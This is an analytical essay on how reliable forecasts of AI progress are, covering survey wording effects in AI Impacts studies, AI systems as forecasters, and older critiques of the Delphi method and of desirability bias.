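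Many forecasts of AI progress have been too slow. Their errors are related, so they are weaker evidence than they seem for moving all forecasts earlier. A median forecast should be too low about half the time. Ten independent median forecasts would all be too low about once in a thousand times, but if all ten depended entirely on the overall pace of AI progress, they would all be too low about half the time. The actual forecasts fall between these extremes, since revenue and mathematical ability are different things but both grew partly because models improved.

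Over other periods, people have not consistently underestimated how fast AI would progress. Every prediction that dated human-level AI before 2012 was too early. Six years after AI Impacts' 2016 survey asked about 32 narrower milestones, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the answers "just right" overall.

Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, so a reader who adjusts a new forecast for past errors may correct the same error twice. Todd says he had underestimated how quickly a benchmark score can rise when it keeps doubling. If a score goes from 2% to 4%, the next steps on that trend are 8% and 16%, but someone who expects it to keep gaining two points will forecast 6% and 8%. He had also given too much weight to the possibility that progress would slow to its earlier pace. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his later forecasts were more accurate. Anyone who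 adjusted those later forecasts toward faster progress because of his earlier record might have made them worse.

When forecasters have recently underestimated progress on similar questions and have not changed their method, it is reasonable to adjust their forecasts of benchmark scores over the next few years modestly toward faster progress. It would usually be better to start from the trend in past scores, which the XPT participants failed to beat. We cannot use either approach to work out how many years to subtract from a date like 2047 for machines that can do every task, because that date also depends on abilities, such as physical work, that most of these benchmarks do not measure.

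### From benchmarks to social effects

A forecaster who is right about benchmarks can still be wrong about what AI will do to society. Epoch AI notes that the tasks in the benchmark RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. In November 2026, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared popular forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The forecasts extrapolate from tests by METR, which measures AI abilities by how long a task would take a person. Naam found that the tasks AI systems could complete in real research were much shorter than the forecasts implied, and that the gap at OpenAI had grown between June and October.

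Economic forecasts have also been more accurate than forecasts of AI abilities. Todd says that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Raising those economic forecasts because forecasters were underestimating benchmark scores would have made them less accurate. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, likewise argues that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, but that the transformation of society they also predicted has not yet happened.

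Revenue is a partial exception, because it measures what customers pay and has grown faster than almost anyone expected. But companies can spend heavily on a technology long before it changes output or employment across the economy.

Mayland argues that AI gains abilities faster than people put them to use, because regulation and manufacturing slow adoption. He applied this to self-driving taxis, which provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. Assuming this share would double every year, he forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The median expert on the panel expected 7.3% in 2027. The actual 2027 share will test whether experts who underestimated AI's abilities have overestimated how quickly people adopt it.

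Even if forecasters agreed about AI's abilities, much of their disagreement about its economic effects would remain. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public how fast the economy would grow if AI progressed slowly, moderately or rapidly. Klement reports in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that, even for rapid progress, only AI industry insiders expected growth above 4% a year.

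### AI systems as forecasters

The best AI systems now forecast short-range questions about as well as the best people. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, becoming the first AI system to do so, and others came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* also reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found the leading systems level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continually updated set of questions. Much like human forecasters, these systems read the news, look up past cases and explain their forecasts, but they use language models to do it and are far faster.

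The comparison between AI systems and superforecasters is indirect. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares current AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how the two would do on the same questions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, warns that recent contests are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. The forecaster nevertheless thinks that AI systems are now close to skilled human forecasters, after doubting this a year earlier.

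None of these results covers the distant future. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, but the human forecasts date from 2024, so nobody can have scored the longest-range questions yet. A one-season contest cannot show whether to trust AI forecasts about 2100 if short-run accuracy did not show which people to trust about it.

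AI forecasters also seem to share a weakness with human ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Asking several AI systems may not help much, because many use the same language models and are likely to make the same mistakes.

Policymakers often need to know what would happen if they acted differently, which is harder to forecast than what will happen. Alexander says that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on questions such as "if this happens, how likely is that?" Even an accurate answer to such a question may not show that one event causes the other. If a party tends to win elections when the economy is already weak, its victory will predict a weak economy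 without causing one. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on a computer strategy game, where researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing, and compare the results.

Developers can also test an AI forecaster on old questions by giving it only the information available at the time, which is impossible with people who remember what happened. In principle, this could produce a long-range record without decades of waiting. But if a language model's training data includes text from 2026, its answers may draw on what happened in the 2010s, even if the developer withholds that news during the test. A fair test of a 20-year forecast from 2006 would need a capable model trained only on text written before 2006.

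## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

A Brier score measures the accuracy of the answer a forecaster gave, but the forecaster might have given a different answer to a different wording. AI Impacts checks for this by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question. The groups should therefore hold similar views, so a large difference between their answers probably comes from the questions. If the versions have the same content, the difference is a framing effect.

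### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts got the date of 2116 by asking about occupations instead of tasks, using the same standard that produced the 2047 date. It asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In both versions, it told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption.

Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, unless an occupation involves something beyond its tasks. Deciding which task to do next might be an example, but that is arguably a task too. The chance of automating every occupation by a given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of automating every task, but the survey found that it was lower. The curve for tasks reaches 50% in 2047, while the curve for occupations does not reach 20% until about 2051. The same pattern appeared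 in 2016 and 2022, when the 50% dates for tasks and occupations were 75 and 104 years apart.

Grace and colleagues point out two other differences between the questions. One is that only the tasks group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This can't explain much of the gap. Even if a disruption would make full automation by 2047 impossible, respondents would have to think a disruption was more than 60% likely for the chance of full automation by then to fall from 50% to below 20%.

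The order of the questions could matter more. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents gave estimates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated when that would happen. Someone who has just said that automating judges will take 80 years cannot consistently say that automating all occupations will take 30. Nobody asked the tasks group to think of the hardest task. If this explains the gap, the later date may be better considered, or respondents may have given too much weight to a single difficult example. AI Impacts could test the explanation by asking half of a future tasks group to first name a hard task and estimate when it will be automated.

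AI Impacts also tested its questions by having people explain aloud how they understood them while taking the survey. Based on these tests, Grace and colleagues suggested in their 2024 preprint that people may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. People may also assume that an occupation is automated only once employers adopt the machines, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

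The wrong definition can make the 69-year gap seem less strange than it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the gap as a framing effect, but describes the earlier date as the one for machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is close to the wording of Müller and Bostrom's older survey. Doing most jobs as well as a typical person is much easier than doing all of them better, so readers would expect a gap under that definition.

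### Years or probabilities

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer, asking half of the respondents for years and half for probabilities. The 50% date for machines that can do every task was 17 years away in the group that gave years and 34 in the group that gave probabilities. The group that gave probabilities also made systematically later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the median answers before any curve fitting:

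| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

The effects of the two wording choices add up. The typical researcher gives a 50% chance within 20 years under one combination of wordings, but only a 10% chance within 50 years under another.

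Grace and colleagues do not explain the effect of the answer format. One possible reason is that asking for the year when an event becomes 90% likely implies that there is such a year, which encourages respondents to give a number even though they could answer "never". Sceptics who are asked for a probability can write 0%, as at least 15% of respondents did for automating every occupation within 50 years. The round numbers in the table also suggest that many people chose convenient figures, and a convenient number of years need not match a convenient percentage.

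Without asking for a date, AI Impacts also had researchers estimate how much of the progress needed for human-level performance their own area had made since they started working in it. If progress continues at the same rate, the median answer implies human-level performance in that area in 19 years. This is close to the 24 years that the combined curve gives for every task and far from the 93 years for every occupation. But it only weakly supports the earlier date, because an area such as computer vision could reach human level long before machines can do everything.

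### Percentages or odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in a public survey that accompanied the XPT. It asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. Their median answer for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

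The institute changed two things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the "1 in X" format and how much from the examples. Both medians are close to the probability given for the future president example, so people may have looked for a very unlikely event on the list and chosen a number near it. An experiment could show the same examples as percentages, or use "1 in X" with only everyday examples.

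The smaller estimates are not necessarily better. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that percentages are awkward for risks below 1% because they require decimals, so people may give whole numbers that are too high. But it warns that readers comparing "1 in X" figures can mistake a larger X for a larger risk. A worried respondent who made this mistake would choose a larger X and appear less worried than they are.

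The experiment raises the question of whether AI researchers' estimates would fall as sharply. Their median for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power is usually 5%. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace doubts that the format matters much here. She argues that someone who thinks the risk is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. But the college graduates also had a median of 5% before they gave 1 in 15 million, which weakens her argument.

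Her better argument is that researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI give similar or slightly higher estimates than those who have not. If 5% were only a product of the format, some of them would probably have noticed and given lower estimates. However, people who already find the risk alarming are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked three random groups of researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar loss of power. One group was asked about this happening at any time, another about it happening within 100 years, and the third about it happening because people could not control AI. The medians were 5%, 5% and 10%. The third should not have been the highest, since losing control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe. Still, a factor of two is tiny compared with 750,000. But all three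 versions asked for a percentage, so they don't show what researchers would say if asked for odds. Researchers are more used to probabilities than the public, and many already have views on AI, so asking for odds would probably change their answers less. The change could still matter a great deal, because even a hundredfold drop would turn 5% into 0.05%.

### A share mistaken for a probability

Survey organisers can also cause confusion by the way they word the results. In November 2025 *Introducing LEAP* reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would choose this scenario in 2030.

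*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, uses an example to show how much the wording matters. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and that 90% of the panel would call progress rapid if it were and 20% would do so if it were not. The expert should then expect about 36% of the panel to choose "rapid" (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2). If the same expert had instead expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", their probability of rapid progress would be only about 4%.

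The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scored answers by squared error, so the expert's best answer was the average, 36%. If it had used absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%, the share the expert expects in the likelier case where progress is not rapid.

Few respondents are likely to have worked this out in the middle of a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. We can't tell from the institute's later correction which question each respondent thought they were answering. The numbers behind the 23% probably include both shares and probabilities.

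The institute asked about the panel so that it could score the forecasts. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. The institute also told titotal that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, which rest on other questions too. titotal accepts both points but recommends asking for people's own probabilities as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026 the panel answered a more direct question about when they expected the same scenario, rapid progress, to arrive.

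The reader who first noticed the error also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the "slow" one included home robots that could load a dishwasher, and respondents had no option for less progress. One of the report's authors replied that people who expected less could still choose "slow" as the closest match. The slow scenario has since proved too cautious about mathematics, since it had AI rarely finding new solutions to difficult problems. But the objection to the survey may still be valid, because respondents can take the middle option as a hint about what is normal.

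### From the answers to a headline date

Analysts also make choices when they turn answers into a date. AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers, but the curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually cannot pass through all three points. One respondent thought an event was 90% likely within 150 years, while the fitted curve put the probability at 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced these curves with ones that match every answer exactly, but the combined forecast hardly changed because most of the original fits were acceptable.

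How analysts combine the curves matters more, though mainly at the extremes. If they average the probabilities, a minority who think full automation may never happen can hold the curve down for centuries. Taking the median probability in each year largely avoids this. Both methods give similar years for a 50% chance. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very little confidence that it is better.

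His most important choice was to combine the answers about tasks with those about occupations, giving each question equal weight:

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculation gives 2110 for occupations, where Grace and colleagues have 2116.)

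Adamczewski combined the questions partly because people who cite the survey tend to choose only one. He looked at 20 works that cited it and found seven that gave a date for tasks or occupations. Grace and colleagues had reported both dates prominently, but only one of the seven works gave both. The other six gave the date for tasks and left out the later date for occupations.

The combined date of 2073 isn't obviously a better forecast. Weighting the two questions equally makes sense if they measure the same opinion equally well, but not if, for example, people think more carefully when asked about occupations. AI Impacts could add a third wording, which would move the combined date again even if nobody had learned anything new about AI. Yet Adamczewski is right that the usual dates already combine different wordings. The 2047 date comes from an estimate of 24 years, which is a compromise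 between the 17 years from one answer format and the 34 from the other.

He recommends reporting the researchers' forecast as two points instead of a single year: a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also recommends showing how much the researchers disagree. The middle half of their estimates for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

### Do respondents have a date in mind?

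Perhaps each researcher has a belief about when machines will be able to do everything, but reports it inaccurately. Random errors could not produce the gaps between the groups, because they would mostly cancel out across hundreds of people. Each wording would have to shift answers in a consistent direction, like a scale that always adds two kilograms. Survey designers could then try to measure the shift and correct for it.

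Many respondents may have no date in mind until somebody asks. They then make one up from things such as a general feeling about the technology, the years listed in the question or the occupation they have just named. If so, they have no existing estimate for a survey to uncover. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" for this reason.

Asking the same people in both formats, some weeks apart, would help distinguish these explanations. If people have stable beliefs, those who give earlier dates than others in one format should also do so in the other, even if everyone's answers shift. The order of respondents, from earliest date to latest, should change a lot if they make up their answers. AI Impacts cannot check this because it gives each respondent only one format. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the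 public about whether AI could have experiences, has the same limitation.

*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) used a more suitable design, but on other topics. Its 1,147 participants, recruited online, answered two sets of forecasting questions in the first of seven surveys and again in the fifth, with the formats reversed. A similar study of AI researchers could also show them their own contradictory answers and ask them to choose one. Those with a real belief should be able to say which answer is closer to it, and should choose the same one months later.

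Asking a question again in the same words is a weaker test of whether people have a stable opinion than changing the wording, because people who make up answers from the same cues will also give similar answers each time. In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task was 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. That consistency could reflect a stable opinion or the same cues in the question.

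The college graduates probably had no particular probability of extinction in mind, since people are unlikely to misreport a belief by a factor of 750,000. AI researchers' answers vary much less with the format, so many of them may have a rough belief, such as "in the next few decades", and make up the exact year. The gap between their answers about tasks and about occupations suggests that even this rough belief depends on what they are picturing.

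### Results that survive a change of wording

Comparisons between years are more reliable than the dates themselves when the organisers keep the wording the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. Both changes were statistically significant among respondents who gave years, and the dates that Portfolio reported from the 2024 survey are earlier still. Answers to both questions therefore indicate that researchers came to expect faster progress, but the size of the change depends on the question.

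However, differently worded questions do not always show forecasts moving in the same direction. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers expected machines to be able to do every task moved one year earlier, while the date for every occupation moved 28 years later. Of the 18 narrower tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016, researchers in 2023 gave later dates for 15.

The order in which people expect events to happen should also be fairly reliable if the events appear in the same kind of question, because a format that makes every date later doesn't necessarily change which task comes first. Comparing a task with an occupation, such as writing a machine-learning paper with working as an AI researcher, is riskier because the questions differ in more than their subject.

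In the experiment with percentages and odds, the ratio between the two risks barely changed. The college graduates rated extinction from any cause 2.5 times as likely as extinction caused by AI when they gave percentages, and twice as likely when they gave odds. Their answers are therefore better evidence of how much of the extinction risk they attributed to AI than of how high they thought that risk was.

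## Do forecasts report attitudes and not knowledge?

People who have no date in mind until a survey asks for one may base their answer on their hopes and fears, as psychologists have suspected since the 1930s. If so, a survey about what machines will do in 2040 mostly measures respondents' current feelings about machines.

### Two studies from 1938

In 1938 the psychologists Douglas McGregor and Hadley Cantril published separate studies, covering more than 600 people in total, of how people predict social and political events. Both found that predictions followed people's values and their attitudes to the subject, and neither found a statistically significant difference between experts and everyone else. The academics in Cantril's study were less certain of their predictions than the bankers, insurance executives and newspaper editors, but OBrien (1978) notes in *The Delphi Technique and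 Educational Planning* that this difference was not significant either.

McGregor did not conclude that people always predict what they want. He thought it mattered most how ambiguous their information was and how important the event was to them. Wishes have little room to work when the facts are clear or the person doesn't care. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, reproduces the results of an experiment in which McGregor asked people how many members the Communist Party of the United States would have the following year. Some people saw the correct membership for the past five years. Others predicted without any figures, and later predicted again with figures that McGregor had multiplied by five:

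| Information | People | Middle half of the predictions | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 246 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | too scattered to average |
| Correct past figures | 376 | 33,000 to 38,000 | 35,100 |
| Past figures multiplied by five | the same 246 | 160,000 to 180,000 | 172,000 |

Without membership figures, 30% of people predicted that the Communist Party would have a million members or more. Fear of communism may have produced some of these guesses, but people may simply not have known how small the party was. When they had figures, even false ones, their predictions stayed close to those figures. The average prediction made with the false figures was 4.9 times the average made with the correct ones.

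Sackman fairly takes this as a sign of how easily an organiser can manipulate forecasts. But the people who saw the false figures used the best information they had and could not tell that it was wrong. Their feelings about communism presumably did not change between their two answers, so they were not just voicing those feelings.

### Sackman's argument

In a 1974 report for the US Air Force, which became the book *Delphi Critique* a year later, Sackman examined about 150 of the hundreds of Delphi studies published by then. He concluded that the method produces "transient attitudes about the future", which people mistake for predictions.

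Sackman's argument starts with the questions, most of which he thought were too vague to have an answer. If a panel were asked when "mass information utilities" will become commonplace, someone thinking of printed books could answer the sixteenth century. Others might think of the telephone or television, or of computer services in every home in the industrialised world, which would put the date after 2000. He compared such questions to Rorschach inkblots, where whatever people see must come from themselves. In one study, panellists' first estimates of the average value of a type of electronic payment ranged from one cent to $100.

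He also thought panellists answered too quickly to analyse anything. He timed himself as a panellist in a study by the telephone company Bell Canada and answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, about 19 seconds each. He told the organiser he had no confidence in his answers. He argued that people answering at that speed fall back on stereotypes such as "the public won't buy it".

Many panellists also have a stake in the answer. Organisers look for prominent people in a field, who usually want that field to matter. The organisers of one study of international computer systems admitted that their 56 eminent panellists were probably biased towards promoting the field's importance.

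In the worst case Sackman describes, the consulting firm Arthur D. Little used Delphi to advise the US government on how much asbestos it was safe for workers to breathe. According to a *New Yorker* article that Sackman cites, only one member of the health panel, Dr Selikoff, had never received consulting fees or research support from the asbestos industry. Selikoff asked why anyone was guessing when studies of workers' deaths had already shown what asbestos did.

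Finally, nobody checks most answers against events, so panellists do not find out when they are wrong. The organisers may instead treat growing agreement as a sign of success. Sackman thought this was a mistake and compared Delphi to an experiment that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. Sherif put people in a dark room with one fixed point of light, which seemed to drift because the eye had nothing to compare it with. When people were alone, they gave very different estimates of how far it moved. In groups of two or three, they heard each other's estimates and soon agreed, although the light had never moved. Delphi panels also converge within three or four rounds.

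The comparison with Sherif applies less directly to a one-off survey, where respondents don't see each other's answers. But AI researchers hear each other's predicted dates at conferences and online, so the whole field could drift towards a common date in the same way.

Experts who give hurried answers to vague questions may be reporting attitudes, but the hurry and vagueness don't prove it. A doctor can recognise chickenpox in a few seconds because of years of practice. Sackman therefore needed evidence that the experts on these panels were not using special knowledge, and he looked for it in studies that compared them with other people.

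### When experts and laypeople agree

Sackman considered a study by Michael Bedford of Bell Canada the most relevant. In 1972 Bedford gave the same long questionnaire about future communication services in the home to 25 housewives and 26 experts in communications, consumer behaviour, sociology and futurism. He found remarkably few differences between their answers.

Sackman had seen something similar when, over several years, he asked his classes of about a dozen graduate students to put the events in Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study in the order they expected them to happen. The students' rankings typically correlated at about 0.70 with the experts'. He called this an informal exercise and made no claims for its validity, partly because the students answered some six years after the experts and could see what had happened since.

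OBrien also cites two studies by Gordon Welty. Nicholas Rescher had asked 58 senior scientists and science administrators how technology would change American values. Welty asked 192 engineering students, and later 43 sociology students, the same questions and reported that their answers did not differ significantly from the experts'. Welty suspected that expertise might be irrelevant to questions about values, so these results are little evidence about whether it matters for questions of engineering.

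Two groups can give the same answers because neither knows anything or because both know the same things. McGregor's participants mostly agreed with one another when they had the correct membership figures, so their agreement was not a sign of ignorance. Bedford's housewives also knew how people spend their time at home and what a family might pay for, perhaps better than an expert in futurism did.

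The only way to tell whether a group is sharing knowledge or ignorance is to compare its forecasts with outcomes, and few of Sackman's studies did this. One that did was a 1950 study by Abraham Kaplan and two colleagues, in which 26 people answered 152 short-range questions about social and technological events. The half who had done better on a test of current affairs and science were right 56% of the time, and the other half 50%. This difference was not statistically significant, but with only 13 people in each half, the study could easily have missed a real one. The test also measured general knowledge, not specialist knowledge of each question.

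Robert Campbell's 1966 doctoral study of economic forecasting is more favourable to experts than Sackman's summary suggests. Campbell compared two groups, and the median forecast of the one with more professional experience was more accurate in 20 comparisons, less accurate in 10, and tied in two. Sackman calls this marginal because it reaches only the 10% level of significance. But a test at the usual 5% level would miss a real two-to-one advantage more than half the time, even if the 30 comparisons were independent.

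Sackman also cites a study of economists' forecasts of US national income between 1953 and 1963. The economists' average error was $10 billion, and predicting the same increase as the previous year would have given an average error of $12 billion. Sackman calls the two errors effectively the same, although the economists' was a sixth smaller.

He put the burden of proof on people who use experts, which is reasonable for an organisation deciding whether to pay for a panel. But his evidence cannot show that experts know nothing extra. Both experts and superforecasters far outscored educated members of the public in the XPT, so on those questions, at least, they knew something the public did not.

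### The defence of Delphi

Sackman's report provoked a whole journal issue of replies. According to OBrien, Helmer called the report a "singularly vituperative attack" that relied almost entirely on misconceptions, but accepted that other criticisms of Delphi were justified.

Joseph Coates, who worked on technology policy, replied in the same issue that Sackman had missed the point. Coates considered Delphi a last resort for complex problems that nobody can model adequately, and valued it because it makes people think and question their assumptions. This is a good reason to hold a Delphi study, but Coates was conceding much of Sackman's case, since a study can be useful to its participants even if nobody should rely on the dates it forecasts.

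In another reply, Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many studies were poor but objected to blaming the method for them. Organisers can write clearer questions, choose less biased panels and ask for reasons. They can do less about the lack of an external check, because even a well-run panel's forecast for 2100 can't yet be compared with the outcome.

Norman Dalkey (1969), a co-inventor of the Delphi method, placed opinion between knowledge and speculation, as a belief with some evidence behind it but not enough to count as knowledge. In his experiments, students at the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated facts that they were unlikely to know exactly. Their average error grew steadily with the spread of their answers, and a group's answers tended to be more accurate on questions where it rated its own competence higher. If the students had been expressing only attitudes, there would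 be no obvious reason for them to agree more, or feel more competent, when they were closer to the truth. But the questions were about existing facts, so the results don't show that people can also tell how much they know about the future.

Later reviewers found that much of the research could not settle the argument. Rowe, Wright and Bolger (1991), in *Delphi*, argue that laboratory studies varied too much to justify dismissing the method. Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, add that experimenters usually tested simplified versions of Delphi on students, who may have no special knowledge to share. In one study that used specialists, staff of a computing company and naval personnel estimated facts from inside and outside their own fields. Over successive rounds, their accuracy improved inside their fields and got worse outside them, which counts against the view that expertise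 makes no difference.

Rowe and Wright counted 12 studies in which Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of separate opinions, two in which it was less accurate, and two ties. Only five of the 12 reported significant improvements over the rounds, and many of the studies used general-knowledge questions or short-range forecasts. The count is a reason to prefer Delphi to a simple average, but it doesn't show that either method works for distant events. Although Rowe and Wright defend Delphi, they accept evidence that experts are better at assessing the present than at predicting change, which brings them closer to Sackman's view.

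### Wishes and involvement

The 1938 studies linked predictions to values in general. More recent researchers have tested whether panellists give higher probabilities to events they want. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, analysed six Delphi studies and found that participants gave higher probabilities to desirable developments, and lower probabilities to undesirable ones, than to developments they felt neutral about. The differences shrank over the rounds but did not always disappear.

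This pattern, called desirability bias, could have more than one cause. People may believe what they want to believe, or they may learn to like what they already expect to happen. Some desirable things are also actually more likely, because people work to bring them about. An experimenter could isolate the effect of wishes by randomly giving some forecasters a reason to want an event, such as a payment if it happens, and checking whether their probabilities rise.

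Even if people's wishes bias their forecasts, the bias affects a panel's average less when its members have opposite wishes. Suppose the evidence supports a 40% chance, and that wanting the event adds ten percentage points to a person's forecast while fearing it subtracts ten. If half the panel wants the event and half fears it, the average is still 40%. If eight in ten want it and the other two fear it, the average rises to 46%, and adding more people with the same mixture of wishes will not correct the error.

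For AI, the direction of the bias depends on the question. A researcher who hopes that AI will cure diseases may give too early a date for very capable machines and too low a probability of human extinction. Someone who dreads losing their job, or dislikes AI companies, may predict that progress will stall because they want it to. AI Impacts asks respondents how good or bad the long-run effects of very advanced machines would be, so analysts can at least check whether people who expect good effects also expect the machines sooner.

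Involvement in a field may also make a person's forecasts too optimistic. In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy (2002) used two large Delphi studies of future technology, from Germany (1993) and Austria (1998), in which participants rated their own expertise on each topic. Those who gave themselves the top rating tended to be too optimistic. Tichy attributes this to their involvement and to underestimating how hard it is to build a technology and get people to use it. The bias was stronger among top self-rated experts in business than among those in universities or public administration.

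Tichy still thinks self-rating is an acceptable way to find experts, but he recommends mixing top specialists with people who know less about the topic and work in different places. That seems sensible whether or not the specialists are right. Much of what the panellists had predicted was still in the future when he wrote, so optimism here mainly means being more hopeful than other participants, and only the outcomes can show whether that was a mistake.

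In the XPT, domain experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Correcting all the experts' forecasts for optimism would have made their AI forecasts less accurate.

### Where AI researchers come from

Attitudes might also explain why AI researchers from different parts of the world give such different dates. In the 2016 ESPAI survey, respondents with a first degree from an Asian university gave machines an even chance of doing every task within 30 years, while those with a first degree from North America gave them an even chance within 74 years. Researchers with Asian first degrees also gave earlier dates in the 2022 and 2023 rounds. However, a researcher's seniority and number of citations did not help predict their date in 2016.

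Both groups publish at the same conferences and can read the same papers, so published facts about machines seem unlikely to explain the 44-year difference between their forecasts. Public opinion about technology varies with people's cultural worldviews, and researchers' opinions may too. But the difference could also arise because the groups work on different topics, know different companies, or understand the English wording differently. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it records where people studied but not the reasons for their answers.

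The regional difference doesn't show which group is closer to the truth. If attitudes explain it, they may have made one group too hopeful, the other too doubtful, or both. Those attitudes would also have to be fairly stable, since the difference has lasted at least seven years.

The combined date depends on who is in the sample. If the conferences attract more researchers who studied in Asia, the date could move earlier without anyone changing their mind. Analysts could check for this by publishing the dates for each region separately, or by holding the regional mix fixed when comparing surveys.

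### Who joins, and what they want to be seen to believe

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that those who worried least about catastrophic risks were the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would have reasons to seek the same things, such as resources or protection from being switched off.

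People may worry less because they don't know the arguments, but those who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and those who find the idea silly may soon stop reading. Knowing the vocabulary could also be a sign of belonging to a community that worries about AI. Somebody could test these explanations by teaching a random half of a group of researchers the main arguments and the best objections to them, then comparing both halves' estimates some months later.

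Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe are probably too high because of who makes them. They argue that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then spend their careers among people who agree. Anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably think it might also do terrible harm. Narayanan and Kapoor add that in the AI safety community a high "p(doom)", a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, has become a way to signal commitment to the cause. They suspect that people who worry about existential risk are also more likely to take up forecasting and stick with it.

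These are plausible mechanisms, but selection can also make estimates too low. A person who thinks AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone may refuse to build it, and so never publish at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. A person who thinks AI is mostly hype may choose another career, which removes a late date from the survey. Selection can also happen partway through a study. Sackman reports that people who dropped out of a study by Bedford had been more critical of it than those who stayed.

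Signalling, too, can push forecasts up or down. In a university department where people regard talk of extinction as science fiction, giving a low probability shows that a person is serious, and giving a high one may make colleagues respect them less. A writer who has built an audience by criticising AI hype would be embarrassed to announce that progress is faster than they expected. So would someone who has spent ten years warning of imminent catastrophe and now thinks it is unlikely. Keeping answers confidential should reduce the pressure to impress others, but people who have repeated a view in public for years may have come to believe it.

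### Forecasts as promises

Sociologists who study expectations about technology are more interested in what people achieve by making a forecast than in whether it is accurate. A researcher who tells a funding agency that a technology could arrive within ten years, for example, is making a promise as well as a prediction. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup et al., 2006) describes how expectations attract attention and money, bring allies together and give them shared goals.

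Harro van Lente, one of Borup's co-authors, had earlier described how such a promise turns into an obligation. Researchers say that something will be possible, and a government or company pays for the work. The researchers must then show progress towards what they promised. Rivals hear of the work and start similar projects because they cannot risk being left behind. By then, many people are working on the technology because they expect others to succeed.

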